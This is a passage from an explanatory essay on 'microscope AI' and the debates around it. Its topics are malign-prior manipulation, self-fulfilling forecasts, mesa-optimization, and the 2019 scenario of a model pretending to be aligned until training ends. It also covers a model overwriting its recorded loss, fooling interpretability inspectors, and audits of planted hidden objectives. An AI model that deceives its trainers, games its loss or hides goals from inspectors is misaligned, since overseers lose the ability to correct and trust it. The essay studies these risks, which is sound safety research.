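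A commenter replied that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals make officials trust an expert, and send those signals without building a copy of the government. The commenter also denied that good predictors always favor speed, since theories in physics can take an enormous amount of computing to work out. Nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation error can sometimes change everything, as when a thin layer of air next to a wing determines how the wing behaves. Nobody in the exchange showed whether a small error would matter that much here.

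Another reply relies on the guarantees that make the universal prior attractive. A commenter on a later post pointed out that these guarantees have a computable version, for a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. If a 1,000-bit program within those limits gets every digit right, the predictor's total loss (using base-2 logarithms) can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however long it runs. So a manipulative program can't mislead people indefinitely. But giving a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens adds only about 10 bits to the loss, so the limit allows about a hundred disastrous mistakes. Another commenter observed that a program with goals can also wait any length of time before making a false prediction.

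That discussion took place under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong because, if the evidence really suggests that someone is simulating us, we should believe it too, and then there is no attack. He now thinks the universal prior is flawed because it doesn't account for the predictor running on a computer in the world it is predicting. Under that prior, the fact that the data come from a robot's camera, and not from the middle of a star, is a coincidence that needs explaining. The hypothesis that we are being simulated by someone who cares only about decision-makers would explain it with little added complexity.

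Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have the computing power to do so. Each time an important moment passes without interference, it becomes a little less likely that they exist. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure the question matters for AI alignment at all.

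Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks the problem matters a lot. In her review of Xu's post, she argued that it is more general and that the universal prior is just a convenient setting for it. She says an AI system is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to estimate what distant civilizations would do. It doesn't need to simulate those civilizations, much as an economist can reason about a market without simulating every trader. If she is right, penalizing hypotheses that take longer to run doesn't prevent the problem, and neural networks could have it too.

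A commenter objected that people don't think this way, and that no argument about simulators would persuade a normal person to stab a family member. Kosoy answered that people have done terrible things because they expected gods to reward them. The commenter preferred to solve the problem by discouraging an AI system from thinking about such questions without close supervision.

Christiano's original scenario gives little reason to worry about the networks people train today, which couldn't simulate a universe even if the prior favored it. Kosoy's version is harder to dismiss for much more capable models, but it requires a model that thinks at length about who might be watching it and what they want. Training on internet text could prompt such thoughts because that text includes this debate, whereas DNA data contain nothing that would.

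### If nobody uses the predictions

Christiano's manipulators want to influence people who base important decisions on the prior. He thought they probably made up the largest part of the prior's weight in those cases. With microscope AI, nobody reads the forecasts, so a false one would lose the manipulators some weight and gain them nothing. They would do best to keep predicting accurately forever.

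But people do make important decisions based on what they find inside the model. Anyone who wanted to influence those decisions would have to plant something for the inspectors to find. A false forecast raises the loss as soon as the true data arrive, whereas a misleading pattern in the inner layers doesn't raise it as long as the final predictions stay right. In principle, a model could predict blood samples perfectly while its most readable features were misleading about the cause of a disease.

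In practice, misleading inspectors would be much harder than skewing a forecast, which is a single number that everyone reads the same way. The manipulators would have to foresee which tools people will have, how those tools will break up the model's representations, and how researchers will interpret the pieces. The false story would also use parameters that could otherwise improve predictions. Because a real network has a limited number of them, training would tend to remove the story.

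The inspectors have two further defenses. A model with such a scheme would have to contain something that searched for ways to influence them, and they are meant to stop if they find anything like that. Hubinger thought that using interpretability tools to detect and prevent all optimization could solve the malign-prior problem entirely, if it worked. The inspectors can also test what they read, as Goodfire's researchers did when they tried fragment length on patients from another study. Tests catch false claims, but they wouldn't catch a true discovery that somebody had placed in view because of what people would do with it, such as an easy way to make a dangerous virus.

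Leaving the predictions unread doesn't remove the motive for manipulation in Christiano's argument, but it makes manipulation much harder. It protects people most when they want facts about blood or weather that they can check for themselves, and least when they want advice about a decision they will make only once.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Prediction can also go wrong without any hidden agent. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a prediction machine, and much of the discussion that followed was about forecasts that affect the events they predict. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true because someone made it. A self-refuting prophecy becomes less likely to come true, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and avoid it.

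Suppose a model forecasts the chance that a bank will fail this month, and the bank's customers read the forecast. If the model gives a chance of 0.5, many customers withdraw their money and the chance really becomes 0.5. If it gives 0.05, nearly everyone stays calm and the chance really is 0.05. Both forecasts are accurate. When a forecast *q* makes itself true in this way, its expected loss is

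−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

which comes to 0.693 for the forecast of 0.5 and 0.199 for the forecast of 0.05. The second gets the better score because it makes the future easier to predict.

In this case the better outcome also has the lower expected loss, but that is luck. Suppose a forecast of 0.97 would start a panic that raised the bank's chance of failure to 0.97. The expected loss would be lower still, at 0.135, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is even more predictable than one that will probably survive. The loss doesn't depend on which outcome people would prefer.

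How strongly training pushes a model toward such forecasts depends on the training method. If developers train several models, let people read the forecasts, and keep the model with the lowest loss, they are directly selecting for predictable outcomes. Ordinary parameter updates are less direct. Each update treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it, so the model may settle on 0.5, 0.05 or 0.97, depending on where it started. It may also never settle, especially if people's reactions to its forecasts tend to make them wrong.

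Even so, a model and its users can drift into a pattern that nobody chose. If people often ask a model what they will do next, some of them will do what it predicts. Their behavior then becomes a little more predictable, which strengthens the pattern the model learns from, and its next prediction pushes them further in the same direction.

A microscope avoids this loop in two ways. First, people can train it entirely on past data, and a forecast made in 2026 can't affect whether a bank failed in 2008. Second, nobody reads its forecasts, so even if developers trained it on new data every day, a forecast that a bank would fail couldn't frighten the bank's customers. Either is enough to keep a forecast from changing the outcome it's scored against.

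A slower feedback loop remains, because people act on what they learn from inspecting a model. Suppose doctors read about the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's and start using fragment length in diagnosis. Later hospital records would show a much stronger link, partly because doctors had used fragment length to make the diagnoses. A second model trained on those records would seem to confirm what the first one found. This loop wouldn't reward the model for manipulating people, but it could still mislead them. Researchers can avoid this by keeping some records from before the discovery, or by checking the diagnosis in a way that doesn't use fragment length.

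### Keeping the outputs

People would lose a lot by never reading a predictor's outputs, so other researchers have tried to make the outputs safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model on a fixed set of data to estimate how likely statements are to be true. This keeps the first of the microscope's protections, but the proposal gives up the second by letting people and other software use the estimates.

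Their main rule is that the effects of a prediction may not influence training. Developers can't reward the model for what its predictions bring about, or choose between versions of it by how well they did once people were using them. Changes that its predictions cause in the world can enter the data for a later model, but only as ordinary observations. The model may still predict the effects of its own forecasts. When several forecasts would each make themselves true, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people can read and audit, whereas microscope AI doesn't require anyone to make that choice.

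The design would also record most sentences in the training data as "this author claimed X" and keep plain "X" for measurements, proofs and hypotheses the model has to assess. Otherwise, a model trained on human writing might learn to repeat what people say, including their lies and self-interested statements. Someone studying the model's internals would also need to distinguish what people claim from what is true, as Olah's lists of masculine and feminine words showed.

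Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and *C* is how much training can increase that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times as common, the probability is at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't supply actual values. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards harm. Both claims are plausible, but the proof assumes a bound on *C*, and nobody has measured either quantity in a real system.

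The paper applies this reasoning to predictors that explain the data through a "hidden strategic actor", which is close to Christiano's worry, but it answers only part of that worry. The theorem limits how often training produces a dangerous departure from the ideal predictor. Christiano's argument is about the ideal predictor itself, and if that were malign, getting closer to it wouldn't help. The paper assumes that the ideal predictor is safe once a separate check blocks predictions that seem too harmful, but it leaves open whether the ideal predictor would recognize every relevant danger.

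Hubinger returned to the subject with several coauthors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how people might use a powerful predictor by giving it a condition and reading its prediction. For example, they might ask what text they would see if someone published a full solution to AI alignment a year from now. The model could predict that the most likely author of such a text is a deceptive AI system that wrote it to manipulate them. Its prediction would then contain the manipulation, even though the model was only predicting. A less intelligent model couldn't reproduce such a text exactly, but Hubinger and his coauthors warn that its best guess "could still be quite dangerous".

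This argument is similar to Christiano's but requires no assumptions about other universes, because the manipulator is an AI system that might exist on Earth within a few years. That system could influence people just by publishing something it expects an earlier predictor to imitate.

People who use the outputs can lower the risk by choosing their conditions carefully. They can ask for the work of human researchers, or for text from a time when capable AI systems were rare, although the second option leaves out whatever those systems have discovered since. They can also guard against self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The answer then can't be chosen for its effect on the outcome, but it may be wrong about the world in which people do read it. For example, a bank that would survive if nobody heard about its problems may still fail once its customers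 hear about them.

Researchers using a model as a microscope would look for the regularities it had used to predict past data instead of asking it for a text from the future, so it would have less reason to work out what a deceptive AI system would write. But if the past data include a lot of text by such systems, the model has to learn how they write and what they are trying to achieve in order to predict that text. Researchers who study that part of the model would be reading about manipulation, and they would need a way to tell whether the model had only described it or had begun to practice it.

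## Can a predictive model be kept from becoming an optimizer?

A model might predict by applying many rules of thumb or by running its own search, and its training score doesn't show which. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for this kind of learned search and argued that it could be dangerous even if nobody intended it.

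*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by the search it runs internally, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching by comparing possible designs. Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. The network it produces is usually more like the cap. If the network runs its own search, as the designer did, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one people used in training.

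"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares training a model to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. A plant follows simple responses that evolution has tuned over many generations. People make plans, but their goals are things like food and company rather than passing on their genes. Some decide not to have children, which makes sense given what they want, even though it fails by evolution's standard.

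### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to show when a search would pay off. Suppose training can do a total amount of work *P*, and the data contain *N* kinds of case that each need a different strategy. Training can put its work into rules for each kind of case. It can also give the model the ability to do an amount *x* of searching whenever a case comes up, at a cost of *f*(*x*). The work that goes into each case is then

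(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Training has to divide its effort among all the kinds of case, whereas the model can apply its whole search to whichever case it faces. Suppose training has a total effort *P* of 1,000 units, and each unit of search takes 10 of them to build. With one kind of case, rules provide 1,000 units of work and search provides at most 100, so rules are better. With 100 kinds of case, rules provide only 10 units for each, while search can still provide 100.

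The authors admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and other factors also affect whether training favors rules or search. Developers typically use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favors rules, as does a penalty on running time. A preference for simple networks favors search, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. Predicting people may also favor search, since a network that can reason about how people choose could reuse that ability to make its own choices.

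These pressures are much stronger for some microscopes than for others. Internet text is extremely varied and people wrote nearly all of it, so a model of text is under more pressure to learn a search algorithm than a model of DNA fragments.

### A halt instead of a better goal

Hubinger points out that halting at any optimization spares the inspectors from having to decide whether a model's objective is a good one. But the rule rejects harmless optimizers along with dangerous ones. It also works only if there is a sensible theoretical distinction between modeling and optimizing, and if the tools can detect optimization before the model can hide it.

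### Walkers on a grid

Predictive models are hard to distinguish from optimizers in theory. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts the next step of people who always take the shortest route across a grid with some squares closed.

On a 3-by-3 grid, a walker starts in the bottom-left corner and wants to reach the top-left corner. The square between them is closed, so the walker steps right. From there, the walker can go up to the center, two steps from the goal, or continue right to the bottom-right corner, four steps from the goal. The model should predict the center. If the center is closed too, the only remaining route runs around the edge, and the model should predict the bottom-right corner.

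A model could memorize every map this small. But a 10-by-10 grid with a fixed start and goal has 98 other squares, which makes 2⁹⁸ possible maps, or about 3 × 10²⁹. To be right about new maps, the model needs a general method. For example, it could start at the goal, where the distance *d* is 0, and work backwards, giving every other open square *s* the distance

*d*(*s*) = 1 + (the smallest *d* among the open squares next to *s*)

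The model would then predict a step to the neighboring square with the smallest distance. This is a search for the best route, with the objective of using few steps. Under the 2019 definition, the model contains an optimizer, so the inspectors would have to stop.

Yet the model uses the walkers' objective only to predict their turns, not to get anyone across the grid. Suppose the walkers take a wrong turn one time in ten. The model gets the lowest loss by giving the right turn a probability of 0.9 and the wrong turn 0.1, although the wrong turn never makes a route shorter. If a new group of walkers prefers shade to short routes, the model has to search for shady routes instead.

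Hubinger thought this would be a problem for any model of the world that can work out the best action for an agent in some situation. Such a model quite likely has to run some kind of optimization to do so.

### What to do about the search

One fix he mentions is to rule out such questions. Developers could leave the walkers out of the data, but they would also have to leave out economics, politics and most human writing. Even that might not be enough, because things without goals can also settle into an optimum. For example, proteins tend to fold into low-energy shapes, so a model that predicts their shapes might learn to search for low-energy ones.

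Alternatively, the model could estimate the answers without searching. It could predict that walkers head straight for the goal unless a square is closed, and learn extra rules for the most common dead ends. Developers could encourage this by penalizing running time, but the model would then do worse on unfamiliar maps. According to the 2019 paper, if an optimizer develops anyway, a time penalty can favor one that pursues a simple stand-in for the intended objective, because working out the real objective takes longer.

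Hubinger also allows that there may be another way to make these questions safe. The most promising is to permit searches that serve no goal about the world. The model of the walkers could then keep its search and its accuracy, as long as it used the result only to forecast where the walkers would step. But inspectors would have to determine what each search is for, which halting at any optimization was meant to make unnecessary.

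### Optimizing in one direction

Demski's essay *Partial Agency*, which Hubinger cites on this problem, gives a reason to expect that training a predictor won't teach it to meddle with the world. A forecaster can reduce its loss by improving its forecast or by changing the world to match what it predicted. Demski asks how training can reward only the first.

His answer is that training scores each prediction separately. Suppose a model could answer one question slightly worse, raising its loss by 0.1, in a way that made the next question easier and lowered the loss there by 1.0. Total loss would fall by 0.9. But the update after the first question weakens whatever caused the worse answer. The update after the next question strengthens whatever answered the easier question, which may be a different part of the network that had nothing to do with the trick. Parts that benefit from the trick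 without raising the loss themselves tend to displace the part that performs it. Reinforcement learning can teach such tricks because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

Demski calls these "very rough intuitions" and asks whether anyone can formalize them. He also warns that the argument isn't a direct one against optimizers inside the network. If one coherent search both plays the trick and benefits from it, the updates strengthen that search. A model could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term values.

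Wei Dai described such a model in the comments. Its goal is to lower the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. For a long time the best way to do that is to answer well, but once the model knows enough, it might exploit a software flaw to overwrite the number. Another commenter doubted this, because training should favor goals that are simple and closely tied to the model's inputs. People, for example, care about pain rather than about spreading their DNA. A reply argued that simple goals would score slightly worse on varied data, so enough further training might replace them.

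Demski's argument suggests that a predictor is less likely to learn, step by step, to influence the world. It is much less reassuring about a model that already has a goal, because such a model can keep its loss low, leaving little for training to correct.

### Pretending until training ends

A model that already has a goal might also behave as if it didn't. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a robot on another 3-by-3 grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first run or the second. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B on the last three runs, it reaches B three times.

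More generally, if there are *k* runs after training, pretending gets the robot to B *k* times, while going straight there gets it to B once. So pretending is better for the robot only if *k* is more than 1. People never deploy a microscope, so *k* is zero and it gains nothing by pretending. This is an advantage over a model that people intend to deploy. But a model that wrongly predicted its own deployment would still have a reason to pretend, and so would one that aimed to influence its inspectors.

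Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, know that training is selecting for some objective and roughly what that objective is, and expect that training will eventually be unable to change it. A model of DNA would probably meet none of these conditions. A model of internet text could plausibly meet the last two, because it can learn about training from its data, which may include the 2019 paper. It is harder to explain why a pure predictor would have a long-term goal. Hubinger and colleagues thought such goals were most likely when doing well in training required planning across episodes, and predicting the next word doesn't require that.

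Checks during training are meant to catch deception before a model can hide it, but retraining after every halt gives optimizers more chances to slip through. Suppose the tools catch 90% of optimizers and never raise a false alarm. If half of all training runs produce an optimizer, about 9% of the models that pass are optimizers. If 99% of runs produce one, the figure is about 91%. This approach therefore works well only if predictors that don't search are reasonably common, and the walkers suggest that they may be rare when the data describe people making choices.

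### A chess network that looks ahead

Researchers have found something very similar to the walker example in chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search algorithm written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. The network is given one position and chooses a move in a single pass. Its developers had trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so it was a predictor of an optimizer's output.

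The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network could solve and a weaker version couldn't. They then altered each position slightly and copied the network's activity on one square from the altered position into the original. If the network needed the information held on that square, the change would make it less likely to choose the right move.

One important square was the destination of the player's following move, made after the opponent's reply. Copying the activity there in a middle layer reduced the odds of the right move as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13% would. For the most important of the remaining squares, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

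A search compares several lines of play rather than looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead and compares lines depends heavily on the position. Training on prediction therefore produced something close to a search, though chess may encourage this more than most subjects do.

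*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead. If so, inspectors who find a search still don't know how much it affects the model's answers.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence from language models is Anthropic's couplet experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so the plan had also shaped them.

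In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, Claude, which outsiders can't check. Claude had also been trained to do more than predict. The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some base and some instruction-tuned. Base models are trained to predict text and are the closest thing to a pure predictor in these experiments. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests.

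The researchers steered each model with a difference of averages, like Carter and Nielsen's bolding vector. They averaged the model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages at the end of a new first line. Without steering, one model, Gemma 2 9B, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

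Researchers tested whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second line, then having the model fill in the missing word. Every model, including the base models, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The evidence was generally weaker in smaller models and base models. So training a model only to predict text is enough to produce some of this kind of planning, and further training strengthens it.

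Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also affects the words before it. In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" before "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

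Couplets were harder. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often worked and changed the words leading up to it, but those words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models they studied seldom plan far ahead. They may have understated how much the models plan, because their rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them. The two teams also used different models and steering methods, but they agree that planning increases with size. That is a problem for a rule against all optimization, because a useful microscope would be much larger than any of these models.

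Hanna and Ameisen also show how easily inspectors could wrongly conclude that a model is planning. They trained small classifiers to guess, from a model's activity, which animal it would introduce in the next sentence of a story. For some models the guesses were fairly good. But when the researchers substituted activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction between places where researchers can read the coming rhyme and places where changing the activity changes the rhyme, and only the latter are evidence of a plan.

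Apparent planning in a base model may also be a by-product of predicting people who plan. Poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model can predict a poem better by guessing which rhyme the poet has in mind. This guess is just a prediction while the model reads someone else's poem, but it starts to work as a plan when the model writes, because the model's own words become its next input. People using the model as a microscope would only have it read text.

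Training on prediction may also do less to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the model is always given the correct earlier words, even when it predicted them wrongly. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still get "accountant" right. A model trained by reinforcement on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes. This fits Demski's argument and is a good reason to build microscopes from models trained only on prediction.

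### Planted behaviors

A model wouldn't try to hide a rhyme, so researchers plant hidden objectives to test whether tools can find them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They had trained a language model to have the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during its later training. Teams of auditors who hadn't been told about the objective identified it, partly by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active.

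The audit shows that interpretability tools can help auditors find an objective they don't know about. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained the model to have that objective, and Szablewski and colleagues suspected that objectives trained in this way are unrealistically easy to find.

Researchers gave two small language models harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each quirk in several different ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

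The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the quirk. It was often harder to find when they built it into the model's original post-training than when they added it afterwards. It was generally much harder to find in "student" models that had learned it from another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

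All of these models had training beyond prediction, and none of them was trying to hide anything. A goal that arose naturally in a predictor would come from its ordinary training data, and the experiment suggests that this could make it harder to find than most planted goals. Inspection tools can reveal things that people never thought to look for, such as Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken belief that it was being tested. But an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

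### No optimization, or no goals?

For some data, it is still reasonable for inspectors to stop if they find any optimization. A model of DNA fragments has no obvious need to plan, so inspectors who found it planning would have good reason to stop, even if the plan looked harmless.

The rule won't work for text or for records of human decisions. A network learned to look ahead by predicting chess searches, and base models learned to prepare for rhymes by predicting text. A team that rejected every model that looks ahead would be left with weak predictors and models whose searches the tools had missed. The rule may also target the wrong thing, since Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure that search was necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worried them.

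For these data, inspectors have to test whether the model has goals about the world. When they find a search, they would need to know where its objective comes from and what its result affects. The search in the model of the walkers passes because its objective changes with the walkers and its result is used only in a forecast. Inspectors should halt if a search keeps the same objective whatever the input, or if it takes the model's own training into account.

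Researchers can already do part of this for a rhyme. In four couplets written by Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering to two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Doing the same for every search in a large model would require a nearly complete explanation of the model, which interpretability teams have found very difficult to produce.

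This test is hardest to apply to models that predict people. The 2019 paper suggests that predicting human behavior might require a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives". A model trained on the letters and speeches of ambitious people could then contain many ambitions about the world, and inspectors would have to show that each one belonged to someone the model was predicting.

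## How has the proposal influenced interpretability research?

Researchers have adopted microscope AI's idea of reading knowledge out of trained models, but have mostly dropped the part that was supposed to make it safe. It is harder to tell how much Olah and Hubinger influenced this work. Some research agendas name microscope AI or cite the posts that described it, which documents the influence. Other projects use the same tools for the same purpose without mentioning it. Those projects would probably exist anyway, because people wanted to learn from networks before anyone thought of doing so for safety, and they built most of the tools for other reasons.

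### Olah's other bets

Olah himself placed more hope in other uses of interpretability. In 2019 he put microscope AI last of four uses. Two years later, after leaving OpenAI to help start Anthropic, he was still cautious about it in a long 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. There he described a ranked list of goals, each a fallback for the one above it.

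At the highest level, people understand a very powerful system so completely that they can be sure it isn't lying to them. Microscope AI is a stronger version of this, in which they understand the system so well that they become smarter themselves. At the next level down, they understand only part of the system, such as its social reasoning, and can tell whether it is being manipulative. Below that, they catch some problems some of the time and can try again. At the lowest level, they can't vouch for the final system, but they have at least learned from earlier ones how common such problems are.

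Olah found microscope AI "really beautiful" but thought it was harder to achieve than an agent or an oracle, and probably less competitive. He said the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

In his ladder, microscope AI requires nearly complete understanding of the model. That requirement turned out to be too strict for extracting knowledge, since Goodfire got a testable idea about Alzheimer's from nine features of a model that nobody understands as a whole. It may still be right for safety, because a team can't be sure a model has no goals of its own without understanding all of it.

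### What later agendas took from it

*Transparency and AGI safety* draws on Hubinger's overview to argue for more interpretability research, on the grounds that all eleven proposals seem to need either good interpretability or myopic models to be inner aligned. Its case for the research therefore doesn't depend on microscope AI in particular. The essay also describes people reading everything a network knows directly from its weights, but they do this to judge the network. In its example, they see that a system built to make paperclips has been learning about biological weapons, and they decide not to let it run the factory. People using the same network as a microscope would read it to learn biology.

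Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) is a clearer record of direct influence. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, listed 19 arguments he had heard for why the field would reduce the risk from AI, including microscope AI, and credited Hubinger's post on Olah's views as the source of several. When a small discussion group scored the arguments, microscope AI came 17th, ahead of only regulation and cooperation between developers. The top two were speeding up other alignment research and detecting deception. Nanda warned that the scores were hot takes, and he wrote the list in one to three hours, so the ranking is weak evidence about the field as a whole, though it agrees with Olah's own priorities.

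In June 2022, Hubinger published a "tech tree" that sorts interpretability tools into eight levels and considers what they would have to do to cope with deception. According to *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (Segerie, 2023), only tools at levels 7 and 8 would help against a deceptive model, and the field had reached level 2. This largely explains why researchers took up the second of Hubinger's two steps and not the first, which needs much better tools.

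Interpretability also became very popular among people training to work on AI safety, though not obviously because of microscope AI. Segerie, who taught some of them, reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at the ARENA training program in June 2023 were about interpretability. He thinks, partly from his own experience, that people with a background in mathematics look for a way to use it and find interpretability "without asking too many questions".

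In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gave microscope AI its own section, after sections on monitoring and controlling models, predicting what they will do, and improving how people train and run them. The idea was by then a recognized application of interpretability research, though its name had come to mean something different.

### A new meaning for the name

In his overview, Hubinger described microscope AI as an alternative to deploying powerful AI. A team would train a pure predictor, check it for optimization, and learn from it without ever deploying it. Nanda kept the idea of learning from a system instead of deploying it, but his one-sentence entry doesn't require the system to be a predictor or mention a check for optimization. He wrote that people might "avoid deploying agents at all" by training systems to do complex tasks, working out how the systems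 do them, and then doing the tasks themselves.

The term "microscope AI" next came to cover a plan to do more science as well as a plan to do without agents. This happened in the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, where a reader was surprised that Nanda had left out speeding up all the sciences by extracting what models have discovered. The reader remembered Olah being excited about this in his interview, but granted that it doesn't clearly make AI less likely to kill people. Nanda replied that he would count it as microscope AI, though the difference might be only semantic. The reader answered that this was "underselling it", since even someone searching the list for the idea hadn't recognized it there.

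*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "microscope AI" for extracting knowledge from any model, without requiring that the model stay undeployed.

Most of the safety argument no longer applies under the newer meaning. The claim in 2020 was that people could get much of the benefit of a powerful system without the danger of deploying it, which is true only if the microscope takes the place of a deployed system. Under the newer meaning, a company can search a model for new biology and also rent it out as an agent, and what the company learns about biology doesn't make the agent any safer.

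Microscope AI in the newer sense also lacks the protection that came from training only on prediction. Even an agent trained to negotiate, which has practice at influencing people, can serve as a microscope.

Knowledge about AI can also add to the danger. Segerie points out that research on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, has already helped people design better models. Hubinger hoped that a careful team would use what it learned from a microscope AI to build other systems safely, but careless teams can also use discoveries once they are published.

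None of this matters much for a model of DNA fragments, and most projects that now fit the newer meaning of "microscope AI" study roughly similar models. The old safety argument would matter again if people began to extract knowledge from far more capable and general models, as some plan to do.

### Goodfire's program

One such plan is Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which Eric Ho wrote in 2025. Ho wants to use interpretability to audit, debug and edit models, to train them better, and to make scientific discoveries. He expects that "extracting insights from superhuman models" will become one of the main ways people do science. His goal for the field is to explain, debug and deliberately design the most intelligent models, so he evidently expects people to use them.

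Ho draws on the work of Olah's circle, but not on microscope AI as a safety proposal. He cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and thanks Olah for comments on a draft. He also compares interpretability to the invention of the microscope, but he means an instrument for studying AI, which would lead to better ways of building it.

Ho's second reason to work on scientific models is that they are good places to test interpretability tools. Their data come from the physical world, so researchers can compare what they find with what is already known. For example, Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Biologists learned nothing new about the tree, but the match with known results gives people more reason to trust the tool where the answer isn't already known.

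The Alzheimer's study went beyond what was known, and it shows how much work it takes to get from a feature to a finding. After the features had pointed to fragment length, Goodfire took seven measurements of it in each of 354 regions of the genome. With 2,478 measurements and only 81 people, some measurements were bound to separate patients from healthy people by chance. To filter these out, the researchers drew 100 random resamples of the group and kept only the 11 measurements that their selection method picked in at least 90 of them. Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the score on new patients from 0.78 to 0.84.

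They also tried the combined formula on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. Goodfire thinks this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The result could also be explained by both Alzheimer's studies having collected patients' blood slightly differently from healthy people's, if the Parkinson's study had not.

Fragment length also did better than methylation alone, but the evidence for this is weak. The plausible range for methylation was 0.29 to 0.79, which overlaps so much with the range for fragment length that 25 patients are too few to show which is better. Cancer researchers had already used fragment length to detect tumors, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining the inside of a neural network. Examining the network gave Goodfire a reason to try fragment length before thousands of other possibilities, a contribution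 the company calls "hypothesis triage".

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page goes further and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks). It is too early to call the finding major, because larger studies are still under way. The page also offers predictions of which genetic variants cause disease, for all 4.2 million variants in the public database ClinVar. The predictions come with explanations, but people are meant to use the predictions themselves, so the model serves as a tool rather than a microscope. A project with the Mayo Clinic has both aims. Goodfire hopes to find new signs of disease inside models of DNA and to help doctors judge whether the models are sound.

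### Glyph

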